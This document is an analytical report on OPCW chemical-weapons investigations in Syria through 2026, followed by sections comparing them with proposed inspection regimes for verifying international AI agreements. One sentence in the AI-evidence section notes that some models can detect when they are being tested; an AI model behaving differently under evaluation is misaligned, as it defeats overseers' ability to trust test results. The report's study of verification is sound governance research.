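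The Secretariat did not report that Syria had refused these visits, so the failure cannot simply be blamed on obstruction. Military sites were dangerous. In 2021, for example, Syria reported that Israeli missiles had hit a former chemical weapons plant. But danger does not fully explain the failure, because inspectors visited the research centre in 2022 and 2023, and Syria had offered to guarantee their safety at Shayrat in 2017. By May 2026 the Secretariat had teams at undeclared locations in central Syria and along the coast. It had probably decided that those places were more urgent than two air bases nine years after the attacks.

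Inspectors lost evidence because of the delay. Crews mixed the sarin in an M4000 bomb shortly before loading it, so an air base might have held residues, spilled ingredients or mixing equipment in 2017. After nine years and a change of government, inspectors are more likely to learn something from flight records and former ground crew than from physical traces at the base.

### The suspension of April 2021

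On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted on a French draft, supported by 46 delegations, to suspend Syria's rights as a member. The draft passed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021). It needed 68 votes, two-thirds of those cast. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that this was the first time the organisation had suspended a member's rights.

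The OPCW's decision, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), barred Syria from voting in either the Conference or the Council, from running for a Council seat, and from holding office in either body or their committees. Syria remained a member with all its obligations because, as Syria Direct pointed out, the OPCW cannot expel members. The practical loss was small, since Syria had no seat on the Council when it voted in July 2020, and in the Conference it lost one vote out of 193.

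The suspension mostly damaged Syria's reputation. Al Bawaba's *Why is Syria Condemning The OPCW?* (2021) reports that Syria condemned the decision as illegitimate and that its representative, Rania Al-Rifai, described it as support for terrorists. Al Bawaba called the resolution "Western-backed", but Brazil, Ghana, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Senegal also voted for it. Russia voted against it and delivered a joint statement for the Collective Security Treaty Organization, its military alliance with five other former Soviet republics. All six members opposed the suspension, as did China and Iran.

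Syria could recover its rights only when the Director-General reported that it had completed all three measures set in July 2020. None was complete in May 2026. The Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026 by adopting a draft decision from Qatar (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026)). It could do so only because the Conference had let it take partial progress into account.

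### Did the pressure backfire?

Before the Conference met, al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* predicted that suspension would probably not make Syria more compliant and might lead it to retaliate by making the investigators' work harder. Events in the months after the vote fitted that prediction.

The Secretariat proposed May 2021 for a new round of talks on Syria's declaration. Syria replied in August and suggested October, then refused a visa to the DAT's lead expert, who had been going to Syria for seven years. Twice that year, visa delays left only UN support staff in the OPCW's command post in Damascus. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* reports these details and also describes what happened to the two Douma cylinders. The OPCW wanted to take them to The Hague, but Syria would not let them leave the country, so the OPCW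 had them sealed in containers and told Syria not to move them without written consent. Syria then reported that they had been destroyed at a site 60 kilometres from where they were supposed to be. The Secretariat asked for an explanation in July 2021 and had not received one by December 2023.

*Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), the OPCW Secretariat's review of Syria's first decade as a member, reports that the 25th round of consultations had still not taken place by September 2023. Syria had added financial and other demands to its objection about the visa. Smaller teams went to Syria in January and April 2023 but could not hold technical talks, and a meeting in Beirut that June did not end the deadlock.

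The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Syria was retaliating for the suspension. The IIT had published its second report, on the chlorine attack at Saraqib, nine days before the vote, and Syria may have been reacting to that as well. Syria had also obstructed the DAT before losing any rights. Losing its vote did not make the government cooperate.

Stronger pressure may have had a slight effect. On 30 November 2023 the Conference recommended that members stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and equipment that could be used for weapons, and help with criminal cases over the attacks. In notes sent a week before the vote and two weeks after, Syria amended its declaration of two research facilities and supplied information on four outstanding issues. Perhaps it hoped to prevent or soften the measures. But the Conference could only recommend these steps, and each state would apply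 them under its own laws.

### Access on Syria's terms

In 2022 and 2023, Syria admitted inspectors to the research centre but kept out the DAT's lead expert and the entire IIT. It had a legal duty to cooperate with all of them, so it probably decided whom to admit based on what they could find out. The centre's staff knew that inspectors would return regularly and could prepare for them. The lead expert would notice changes in Syria's story, and the IIT was trying to find out who had carried out the attacks. The Council's order got inspectors into Barzah because Syria was willing to have them there, but no order got them into a place that Syria was determined to keep closed.

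The orders added more to the written record than to inspectors' access. The 2016 decision put Syria's programme on the agenda of every regular Council session, and the Director-General's monthly reports listed the unexplained chemicals and unmet demands year after year. Syria tried to build its own record, and by September 2023 it had sent the Secretariat more than 200 notes, many alleging that armed groups were storing chemicals or planning to stage attacks. The Secretariat checked the notes against the incidents it was investigating and never found a link.

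Assad's government ignored the three demands of July 2020, and it fell in December 2024. A state's obligations under the Convention survive a change of regime, so the new authorities became responsible for meeting all three demands.

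## What did inspectors find after Assad fell, and what had they missed?

Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. Four days later, Director-General Fernando Arias told the Executive Council that his staff still had serious doubts about Syria's declaration (OPCW, 2024). The new government let inspectors investigate those doubts.

### Back in Damascus

Arias met Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus on 8 February 2025. In March, the foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, promised the Council that Syria would cooperate, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). The Secretariat's teams began visiting sites the same month. In June, Greece's representative told the Security Council that the April visit had produced information Syria had never disclosed, the United Nations reported.

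On 1 June 2025 Arias made the Office of Special Missions (OSM) responsible for checking Syria's declaration, establishing whether attacks had taken place, and identifying the attackers. Each kind of work kept its own legal mandate, but the OSM could now send mixed teams of experts. This made sense because the same retired officer might know both what Syria had hidden and who had ordered an attack. In October 2025 the Secretariat re-established a continuous presence in Damascus.

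Under the Convention, Syria must declare and destroy any finds, while the Secretariat advises and verifies. According to the OPCW, Arias warned in October 2025 that Syria had "neither the technical capability, nor the financial means" to destroy them. The Council responded on 8 October by allowing faster on-site destruction in exceptional cases. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Qatar, Turkey and the United States also formed a planning group with Syria to support the work (Kimball 2026, *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*).

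The search was slow even with the government's help. By 23 May 2026, 14 months in, the Secretariat had visited more than 20 locations and taken 19 samples, according to the OPCW. At that pace, inspectors would need about six more years to visit the rest of the 26 declared and more than 100 suspected locations. They may go faster now because Syria has begun its own review of the places on the Secretariat's list.

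A regional war caused part of the delay. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the Secretariat's staff left Syria on 17 March after credible threats against several locations in the country. They resumed deployments once security had improved.

### Buried barrels and missing cylinders

In August 2025 inspectors took samples from decaying, buried barrels. Laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and the substance it breaks down into. The team returned on 11 January 2026 for four more samples, which indicated another agent. The OPCW has not publicly named either agent or said where the barrels were, how much they held or when someone buried them. The barrels' condition suggests the material was discarded rather than kept ready for use, but this is a guess.

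The Secretariat was less successful near Aleppo, where it went with Syrian officials from 27 to 29 January 2026 to examine storage containers for chemical ingredients, as well as 75 undeclared cylinders. Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), a transcript, records that the inspectors saw more than a dozen large containers when they arrived. The cylinders had disappeared, and Syria's army command opened an investigation. Syria later sent the Secretariat the preliminary findings.

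China's representative referred at the Security Council in September to the "unauthorized destruction" of steel cylinders suspected of being chemical weapons, and urged Syria to keep unrelated government personnel away from such items. These were probably the same 75 cylinders. If so, someone working for a cooperative government destroyed evidence that inspectors had come to see. The loss resembles that of the two Douma cylinders in 2021, although this time Syria reported the disappearance and investigated it. Unless the investigation recovers some of the metal, nobody will be able to establish whether the cylinders held chlorine for use as a weapon or had an ordinary industrial purpose.

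By May the Secretariat thought at least four of the locations it had visited might be places Syria was obliged to declare. It based this on samples, documents and interviews with people who had worked in the programme. The OPCW reported in March that those interviews also supported its earlier conclusion that the old government had not declared everything.

### The discoveries of May 2026

At the start of May 2026 the Secretariat sent a team to several undeclared sites it considered high priority. The sites lay roughly between Hama, Homs and Latakia, according to the United Nations' *UN / Syria Chemical Weapons*. On 24 May, while the team was still at work, the Director-General reported that it had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

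In an interview with Reuters, Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, put the number of rockets and bombs at more than 70, The Algemeiner's *Remnants of Assad’s Chemical Weapons Program Recovered, Syrian Official Says* reports. Searches at three locations also turned up equipment for mixing and storing chemical weapons, and hexamine, which Syria had used to make sarin. Katoub said the searchers had found raw ingredients for sarin as well. At that stage, the OPCW said only that it was still analysing the chemicals.

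Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council on 4 June that the bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the rockets of the type used at Ghouta in 2013. The United States later identified them as M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets. The match with Ltamenah is better documented than the one with Khan Shaykhun, because the IIT had examined bomb fragments from Ltamenah, while the Fact-Finding Mission never obtained any part of the munition used at Khan Shaykhun.

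The former government claimed that it had no M4000s left after November 2013. The discovery of M4000s means that either this claim was false or Syria built more after joining the Convention, which would be worse. The find also makes the IIT's conclusion about Ltamenah more plausible because it shows that some of these bombs survived the supposed destruction, though it cannot show who dropped the ones that exploded.

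Arias said on 27 May that the results confirmed what the Secretariat had believed since 2014, that the former government had withheld information and tried to mislead it. Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, goes further in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (2026), saying the discovery proved that the 2013 declaration was a "deliberate fraud". He is very likely right, given how many weapons were found at undeclared sites, but he gives too much weight to the hexamine, which has civilian uses. He is more careful about criminal liability, noting that prosecutors must still show that a particular official knew of the stockpile, helped to hide it or ordered its use.

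The documents may help with that. Syria handed over 34 sealed boxes on 15 January 2026 and three more, with over 7,500 pages, on 4 March. By June it had provided more than 60,000 pages, according to Syria's UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi. The authorities had also arrested 18 people suspected of involvement in the programme, which al-bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026) called a significant development. Abdulghany writes that those arrested included major generals already under European, British and American sanctions. In September Olabi told the Security Council that Syria was preparing its first court hearing over the use of chemical weapons.

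### What Syria has declared and destroyed

In June 2026 Syria declared two storage facilities, at Al-Qutayfa and Homs, along with a production facility, empty munitions and a nerve agent ingredient. In July the Executive Council approved inspection arrangements for both storage facilities and a plan for verifying destruction at Al-Qutayfa.

The plan covers Category 3 weapons, the Convention's term for unfilled munitions and other equipment for releasing chemical agents (Al-Monitor, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*, 2026). In August an OPCW team checked that the stored items matched Syria's new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. They were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014.

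The OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, repeated that figure at the Conference of the States Parties on 24 November 2026 and spoke of "important progress" in recent months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). A day earlier, Raed al-Saleh, Syria's minister for emergencies, had told the Conference that Syria had destroyed a first chemical "missile" under OPCW verification. *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), from the Syrian state news agency, treats this as a single munition. It may have been the first Volcano rocket destroyed, since the 42 items destroyed in August were all bombs.

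Destroying an empty bomb casing is mechanical work and much easier than disposing of a nerve agent or its ingredients. In September Nakamitsu reported the destruction of bombs, but not of the sarin ingredients or the contents of the barrels. Denmark's representative said at the same meeting that Syrian soldiers had found more chemicals since June.

### Which suspicions were right?

The table sets the main doubts about Syria's declaration against what has come to light since Assad fell.

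| Doubt before December 2024 | Found since | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Syria had not used, converted or destroyed all its chemical bombs | Empty M4000 bombs at undeclared sites | Confirmed, but most of the 2,000 missing casings are still unexplained |
| Syria had handled agents it did not declare | Two agents in buried barrels; another nerve agent ingredient | Probably confirmed, but the OPCW has not said whether these match the agents in its earlier samples |
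| Syria had produced nerve agent at a plant it declared as never used | An additional production facility | Unresolved, because the new facility is probably a different one |
| Syria had made more agent than it declared | Chemicals in quantities the OPCW has not published | Unresolved |
| Syria had left whole sites out of its declaration | Weapons or equipment at several undeclared sites; more than 100 suspected locations | Confirmed, but inspectors have not visited most of the locations |

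No published discovery has cleared Assad's government of any suspicion. The DAT's scepticism about the bombs looks especially impressive, because it had no surviving M4000 as evidence at the time.

The team was right that weapons were missing, but it had not found out where they were. Its best evidence came from places Syria had declared, and the munitions discovered in May were elsewhere. Inspectors also seem to have known less about the rockets than about the bombs. Public accounts of the outstanding issues mention bomb and shell casings but not Volcano rockets, although the full list is confidential.

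The finds so far are also small beside the 2,000 missing casings. Nobody has announced finding a large stock of filled weapons. There may not be one, because the government could have used its remaining agent during the war, let it decay, or destroyed it in secret. A stock may also be at one of the sites inspectors have yet to reach. Nanar Hawach, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told Arab News that a "far larger amount" remained buried. He gave no evidence, and the published record does not support an estimate of how much remains.

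These discoveries had not closed any of the 19 outstanding issues by September 2026. To close an issue, the Secretariat needs an explanation of what happened to everything the issue covers, and finding some M4000s does not account for the others.

### What may never come to light

Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad's government collapsed. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said that the targets included "residual chemical weapons capabilities" and that Israel wanted to keep them from radicals (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The fear was reasonable, because Islamic State had used sulphur mustard in Syria and nobody could be sure in December 2024 who would control the army's stores.

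But if an Israeli air strike hit an undeclared store, the OPCW may never learn how many weapons were inside, and some of the outstanding issues may concern items that no longer exist. In an earlier case, Syria said Israeli missiles had hit al-Nasiriyah 1, an underground former weapons plant, in 2021. Al-bab noted that the plant was itself the subject of an outstanding issue.

Olabi told the Security Council in September 2026 that Israeli attacks had repeatedly interrupted the search, at times halting it completely, and had endangered Syrian and OPCW teams. Syria has other disputes with Israel and so a motive to stress this, but Turkey and Pakistan made similar complaints at the same meeting. In its own reports, the OPCW mentions postponed visits and a dangerous region but doesn't blame any country.

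Katoub told the magazine *Arms Control Today* in May that he did not believe Syria would ever have "a 100-percent accurate declaration", partly because of the strikes and the fighting in the region. The admission is more credible because it is unusual for an ambassador whose government was then trying to recover its rights at the OPCW.

Delays in visiting sites also give others more time to remove materials. Randa Slim of the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, pointed out that former officials may still know where materials are and could sell them to armed groups.

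### Rights restored, and Russia's response

The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, although Syria had not met the conditions set in 2020. Britain and France were among the sponsors. The Conference had authorised the Council to do this in November 2025, in view of "any progress made", and had added the usual statement that its decision set no precedent.

The Council gave up some leverage while most of the suspected sites were unvisited, but the decision was sensible. The suspension had not changed how Assad's government behaved, and keeping it would have punished a successor that was opening sites and handing over archives. Hawach argues that the new government cooperates because it wants sanctions relief and a return to normal diplomacy. If so, an indefinite suspension would have weakened its reason to continue cooperating.

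Russia joined the consensus, but it has not accepted what inspectors say they found. After the first two visits to Damascus, its UN ambassador welcomed the "solid working relationships" that the Secretariat was building with Syria, in *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at a UNSC Briefing*. But by the time of the arrests in May 2026, Russia was mocking the renewed investigation. In September its representative still had "reasonable doubts" that the finds had belonged to the former government rather than to an armed group.

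This explanation is weak for the bombs, because only Syria built the M4000 and Assad's government had always insisted that its stockpile never left its control. It is somewhat stronger for rockets fired from the ground, which would be more useful to an armed group.

The OPCW could answer Russia better than it has. It has not named the sites, so outsiders cannot check who held them during the war, and it has not described the documents its team found there. If they are army records, publishing a few would probably settle the dispute. The Secretariat may be withholding them to protect witnesses or the coming trials.

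Russia and China also object to how the work is organised. Russia called the October 2025 decision on faster destruction a dangerous precedent. It also said that Breath of Freedom, a Syrian-led task force of states supporting the destruction effort, operates outside the OPCW. China wants the OSM to lose its power to assign blame once the work in Syria ends. Neither country proposed another way to pay for or carry out the destruction.

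### Would a challenge inspection have found them earlier?

A challenge inspection request has to name a site, so the answer depends first on which sites any member of the Convention knew about before December 2024. The public record is only enough to roughly separate the known sites from the unknown ones.

| Sites | Who knew of them before Assad fell | Could a member have named them? |
|---|---|---|
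| Barzah and Him Shinshar | The United States, Britain and France, which bombed them in 2018 | Yes |
| Shayrat and Hama air bases | All members, through the IIT's 2020 report | Yes |
| Al-Nasiriyah 1 | All members, because Syria had declared it | Yes |
| Undeclared stores that Israel may have bombed after Assad fell | Israel, possibly only shortly before | Only if Israel had shared the location |
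| Sites of the May 2026 discoveries | No foreign government, as far as is publicly known | Unknown |
| Most of the other suspected locations | The OPCW has not published its sources | Unknown |

Israel is the country most likely to have had useful intelligence, but it has never joined the Convention and so could not have requested an inspection. It would have had to give the location to a member willing to make the accusation. Israel could not have named additional sites under the 2013 decision either, because only members had that power.

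Most of what is known about the new leads suggests that they came from Syrians rather than foreign intelligence. Former weapons experts talked to the Secretariat, and Syrian teams spent months searching alongside the inspectors before they found the munitions. Army Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) attributes the list of more than 100 locations to information gathered since the government's collapse. Foreign governments that had watched Syria for years may still have passed on old files once inspectors could use them, and a site could have come up in both an intelligence report and an interview.

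Even if a member had known where the bombs were, Syria would have had up to five days' notice of a challenge inspection and could easily have moved them. An M4000 weighs 350 kilograms when full, so the 42 that Syria destroyed in August would have weighed less than 15 tonnes, perhaps one or two lorry loads. Inspectors would have found the bombs only if the guards were careless or the order to move them came too late.

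Buried barrels and a production facility are harder to clean up. Nobody can dig up leaking barrels and clean the surrounding soil in five days without leaving signs, and a factory's drains, pipes and foundations hold residues. With good information about either, a challenge inspection might well have produced evidence. But the inspectors would have needed to know quite precisely where to dig, because they would have had only 84 hours unless Syria agreed to more.

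After Assad fell, inspectors had willing hosts, former insiders to question and no time limit, yet they worked for 14 months before they reported the first undeclared munitions. A single inspection under Assad would have had none of those advantages. It would have needed a very good tip and access from a government that had refused visas to the OPCW's experts.

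## What rules and evidence would an investigation of a suspected AI violation have?

The investigations in Syria relied on a treaty and on chemical evidence. At the end of 2026, anyone who suspected a government of running a secret AI project would have no comparable treaty to invoke and would be looking for very different evidence.

### Oversight in late 2026

The most prominent American commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December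 and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

An auditor hired by a company will probably see only what the company agrees to show, and foreign governments cannot send auditors of their own. Companies also publish safety frameworks, but these have been uneven. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, cites frameworks that lacked firm commitments and leading companies that fell short of promises to invest in safety. Like Syria's declaration, such disclosures have to be tested by someone else.

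Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act let the European AI Office demand documents from a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, and evaluate the model through an online interface or by examining its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine. Neither article mentions entering a building. The Act also exempts purely military systems, so it would not cover a government's secret weapons project.

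The UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The compact is still a proposal, and "independent checks" could mean anything from a questionnaire to an inspection.

No known international agreement gives inspectors the right to enter an AI facility to check how a state develops AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI relies on national oversight bodies and reports from its members. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer because it allows challenge inspections at any location in a member state, including a data centre, but the suspicion would have to concern chemical weapons.

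### Who could demand an inspection?

Researchers have proposed rules to fill this gap. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) sorted ten methods by what they require. Five, including satellite images and whistleblowers, need little or no help from the suspected state. Three are kinds of inspection, which need its permission, and two need special hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that six included challenge inspections. They left open who would run such a system and what would trigger a response to a violation.

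The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has written a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs (the long computations that produce models) of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It would also require states to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips that the draft uses as its unit of computing power.

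Any party to the draft treaty could request a challenge inspection on the basis of "credible information". An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would have to approve it by consensus. The inspected state would then have 24 hours to let the team in, and officials from another party could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each state would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

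According to the draft's commentary, these inspections are modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the draft reverses the Convention's most important rule. The Convention requires a large majority to stop an inspection, whereas the draft requires both Council members, the United States and China, to agree before one can start. Nothing bars a member from voting on an inspection of itself, so each could block any inspection on its own territory, and these are the two countries whose compliance matters most. The suspected state would also have to approve the inspectors. Agreeing on lists of inspectors in advance would help, but Syria stopped a round of talks for years by refusing a visa to one expert.

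A state that suspects a violation could also ask the suspected state for an explanation. The suspected state would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Convention allows. The draft is unclear on whether a state must ask for an explanation before it requests an inspection. Members of the Convention have argued over the same point.

A party would need less agreement from others to use force than to get an inspection. A single party with "credible evidence" of a prohibited project could sabotage or even bomb the facility as a last resort, and the Council would review the action afterwards. A government that failed to get consensus for an inspection might conclude that force was the only option left. This looks like a serious flaw, given that three governments bombed Barzah without first requesting a challenge inspection.

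A later MIRI paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), lists 28 ways to check whether a state is conducting banned research. One is an international search warrant, which would have a different decision-maker, an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. The judge could approve a search of buildings, files and computers. The host would have a say in choosing the judge but not in each decision, so it would find a particular search harder to block. The paper offers this only as a possible design feature and does not draft the rules.

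### Who would establish the facts?

MIRI's draft has no equivalent of the Fact-Finding Mission or the Investigation and Identification Team. The closest thing is the Information Consolidation division of the treaty's technical body, which would collect declarations, intelligence and whistleblower reports. The division's analysis could lead the Council to consider an inspection. The Council could also ask the technical body to compile documents or hold closed technical sessions.

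The draft does more to test declarations. Each state would submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days, listing their locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it every 90 days. Inspectors could compare the register with sales records and watch as chips moved between sites. The Declaration Assessment Team did roughly the same work in Syria, but inspectors of chips would have the advantage of manufacturers' own sales records.

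The United States and China would also each run an independent assessment. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it received, because neither would accept less. But the draft provides no third body to decide which assessment was right if the two conflicted.

Under the draft, the technical body's Director-General could still set up an investigative team by creating a new division, much as the OPCW's Director-General set up the Fact-Finding Mission on his own authority. But either Council member could veto the decision, so a team investigating one of them would probably not last.

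The proposals also differ from the OPCW's practice in what investigators would have to prove. MIRI's draft avoids the problem of proving intent, which arose with chlorine, by treating any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. An undeclared cluster would be a violation even if investigators never learned what it had computed.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a verification system could also presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. The Investigation and Identification Team chose not to draw that conclusion about Syria. The presumption would discourage obstruction, but a state might also refuse in order to protect an unrelated military secret.

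### What a training run leaves behind

A training run could be over before inspectors arrive. Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100s would reach the draft's limit in about 28 hours, and 1,000 in 12 days. A more ambitious project would take longer, and Baker and colleagues had in mind thousands of chips working for months. But investigators would often have to reconstruct past events, as the OPCW did in Syria.

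Investigators of a suspected AI violation would in some ways have less evidence than the OPCW had in Syria. A chemical attack leaves casualties, as well as residues and munition fragments that laboratories can test. A training run injures nobody at the time and may have no witnesses outside the project. It also leaves no residue on the chips, so an H100 used to train a prohibited model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions.

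The table gives a rough assessment of the main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | How long it lasts | How a violator could alter or hide it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, cooling and power equipment | Years | By concealing the site or dividing the chips among small ones | Computing capacity, including military capacity |
| Electricity records | As long as the supplier keeps them | By generating power on site or controlling the supplier | Little beyond the scale of activity |
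| Computer logs and training code | Until someone deletes them | By editing them, unless a trusted device recorded them | Training methods and customers' data |
| Model files | Until someone deletes every copy | By copying them elsewhere and erasing the original | The finished product itself |
| Staff knowledge | Years, though memories fade | By intimidating staff or employing very few | Commercial and state secrets |

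#### Buildings and electricity

Large facilities are the hardest evidence to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In a test they cite, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

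The threshold of 10,000 rests on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, and a government that was trying to hide could conceal larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out. They estimate that about a million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips may have no traceable owner. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could put a data centre underground or inside a power station, where its electricity use would attract less attention.

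Chips and electricity bills can show that a site was capable of a prohibited run, but not that one took place. The wiring is a useful clue because training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so investigators would have reason to look more closely at a hall with fast connections. They could also compare electricity use with the computer logs. If the logs showed idle chips during a week when the meter showed full power, investigators would need an explanation.

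*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* takes a gloomier view.

 

The 2026 paper argues that arms control depends on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. That fairly describes the difficulty of judging whether a model is dangerous, but a limit on chips or computation is easier to check because investigators can count chips and measure power.

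#### Model files and logs

A model file would be much better evidence than a building, but it is also far easier to remove. For example, a two-terabyte file would take about 27 minutes to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A hall of 10,000 H100s holds about 1,250 eight-chip servers, along with their cables and cooling equipment, and nobody could plausibly clear it out within days without being noticed.

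During the 24 hours that MIRI's draft allows before entry, a site could send out more than 50 such files over its network connection. The draft's rules for those hours do not mention that connection, so officials could search every vehicle at the gate and still miss all the files.

If investigators obtained a model file, they could calculate a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. Each laboratory could then work on an identical copy, which is impossible with a soil sample. The fingerprint would not show who made the file or what had happened to it before investigators obtained it. The Fact-Finding Mission had the same difficulty with samples that other people had collected.

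Tests of the model might show that it was more capable than the declared training could explain. Scher cautions that such results can justify only further investigation, partly because researchers cannot yet reliably predict how much capability a given amount of training will produce. Some models can also detect when someone is testing them.

Logs could show what the chips had done, but the suspected organisation would normally hold them. Baker and colleagues describe chips with built-in recording and separate devices that monitor the traffic between chips. They expect that determined states could get around both until researchers make substantial progress. Even a reliable device would help only at sites where someone had installed it before the violation, so it would not help at a secret site.

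#### People who know

For now, the most practical evidence may come from staff. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the methods that need the least preparation, though they can't say how well either would work. MIRI's draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It would also let a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but this could defeat the purpose of the interviews, because few people would describe a secret government project in front of an official from that government.

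A secret AI project might leave fewer insiders to question than Syria's weapons programme did. Scher expects AI systems to take over most AI research, after which a violator would need computing power but hardly any human experts. The project would still have technicians and electricians, who might know where the chips were but not what they were used for.

Small research projects would be even harder to find. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s provide. That is below the level at which MIRI's draft requires a declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that better ways of spreading training across many sites could make verification much harder.

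### Examining evidence without exposing secrets

Inspecting an AI facility is simple if the aim is only to count chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but it cites an auditing framework whose highest level, designed to detect active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls on-site inspection established but invasive. It also describes less invasive remote tours, in which an auditor directs the camera, but these give weaker assurance.

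Inspecting code or a model puts secrets at greater risk than taking a chemical sample. The sample may reveal something about a factory's process, but an inspector who copies a model file takes away the product itself. For the training runs that MIRI's draft permits, inspectors could examine the code and data but could not remove them from the facility. The draft's section on challenge inspections requires only that inspectors protect sensitive information and pass on what is relevant to the treaty.

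Scher suggests letting an AI system read an organisation's code and report only possible violations, much as the OPCW's software can hide unscheduled chemicals. Both sides would have to trust the AI system, and the inspectors would also need to know that they had been given the right code.

Where the OPCW uses independent laboratories, Baker and colleagues propose small computing centres that rival states would secure together and use to check each other's claims. They list building these centres as work still to be done.

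## Would investigative teams suit suspicions about AI better than challenge inspections?

A challenge inspection would reach a suspected AI site much sooner than investigative teams like those in Syria, but by itself it would probably show only that the site could have broken the rules. The teams could gather more evidence, though perhaps only after the model was in use.

Suppose State A, State B and other countries have agreed to declare every training run above 10²⁵ operations, and an organisation with the OPCW's voting rules runs the agreement. State A has credible grounds to think that State B has already finished an undeclared run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a hall of 10,000 H100 chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for such a hall, the run would have taken about 35 days.

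In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examined a similar agreement between the United States and China, but nobody has tried either procedure on an AI project. The times and outcomes below are therefore inferences from the Convention's rules and from what happened in Syria.

### A challenge inspection of the hall

If State B used all the time that the Convention's rules allow after the minimum notice, the inspection would go as follows.

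| Stage | Latest end, counted from notice | What State A learns | Secrets exposed | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and vote | 12 hours | Nothing yet | Which hall State A suspects | 31 of 41 Council members |
| Perimeter | 5 days | Which vehicles leave | Movements at the site | Nobody, though State B can use all five days |
| Access | 8½ days | How many chips there are and how cables connect them | The hall's capacity, and code or customer data if inspectors examine the computers | State B, room by room, under managed access |
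| Report | About 39 days | Whether the hall could have carried out the run | Whatever the report includes | Nobody, but a finding of violation needs 28 votes |

The vote would probably not stop the inspection, but the delay could help State B. In five days its staff could erase the logs and move the model file elsewhere over the network, though the inspectors would still find the chips.

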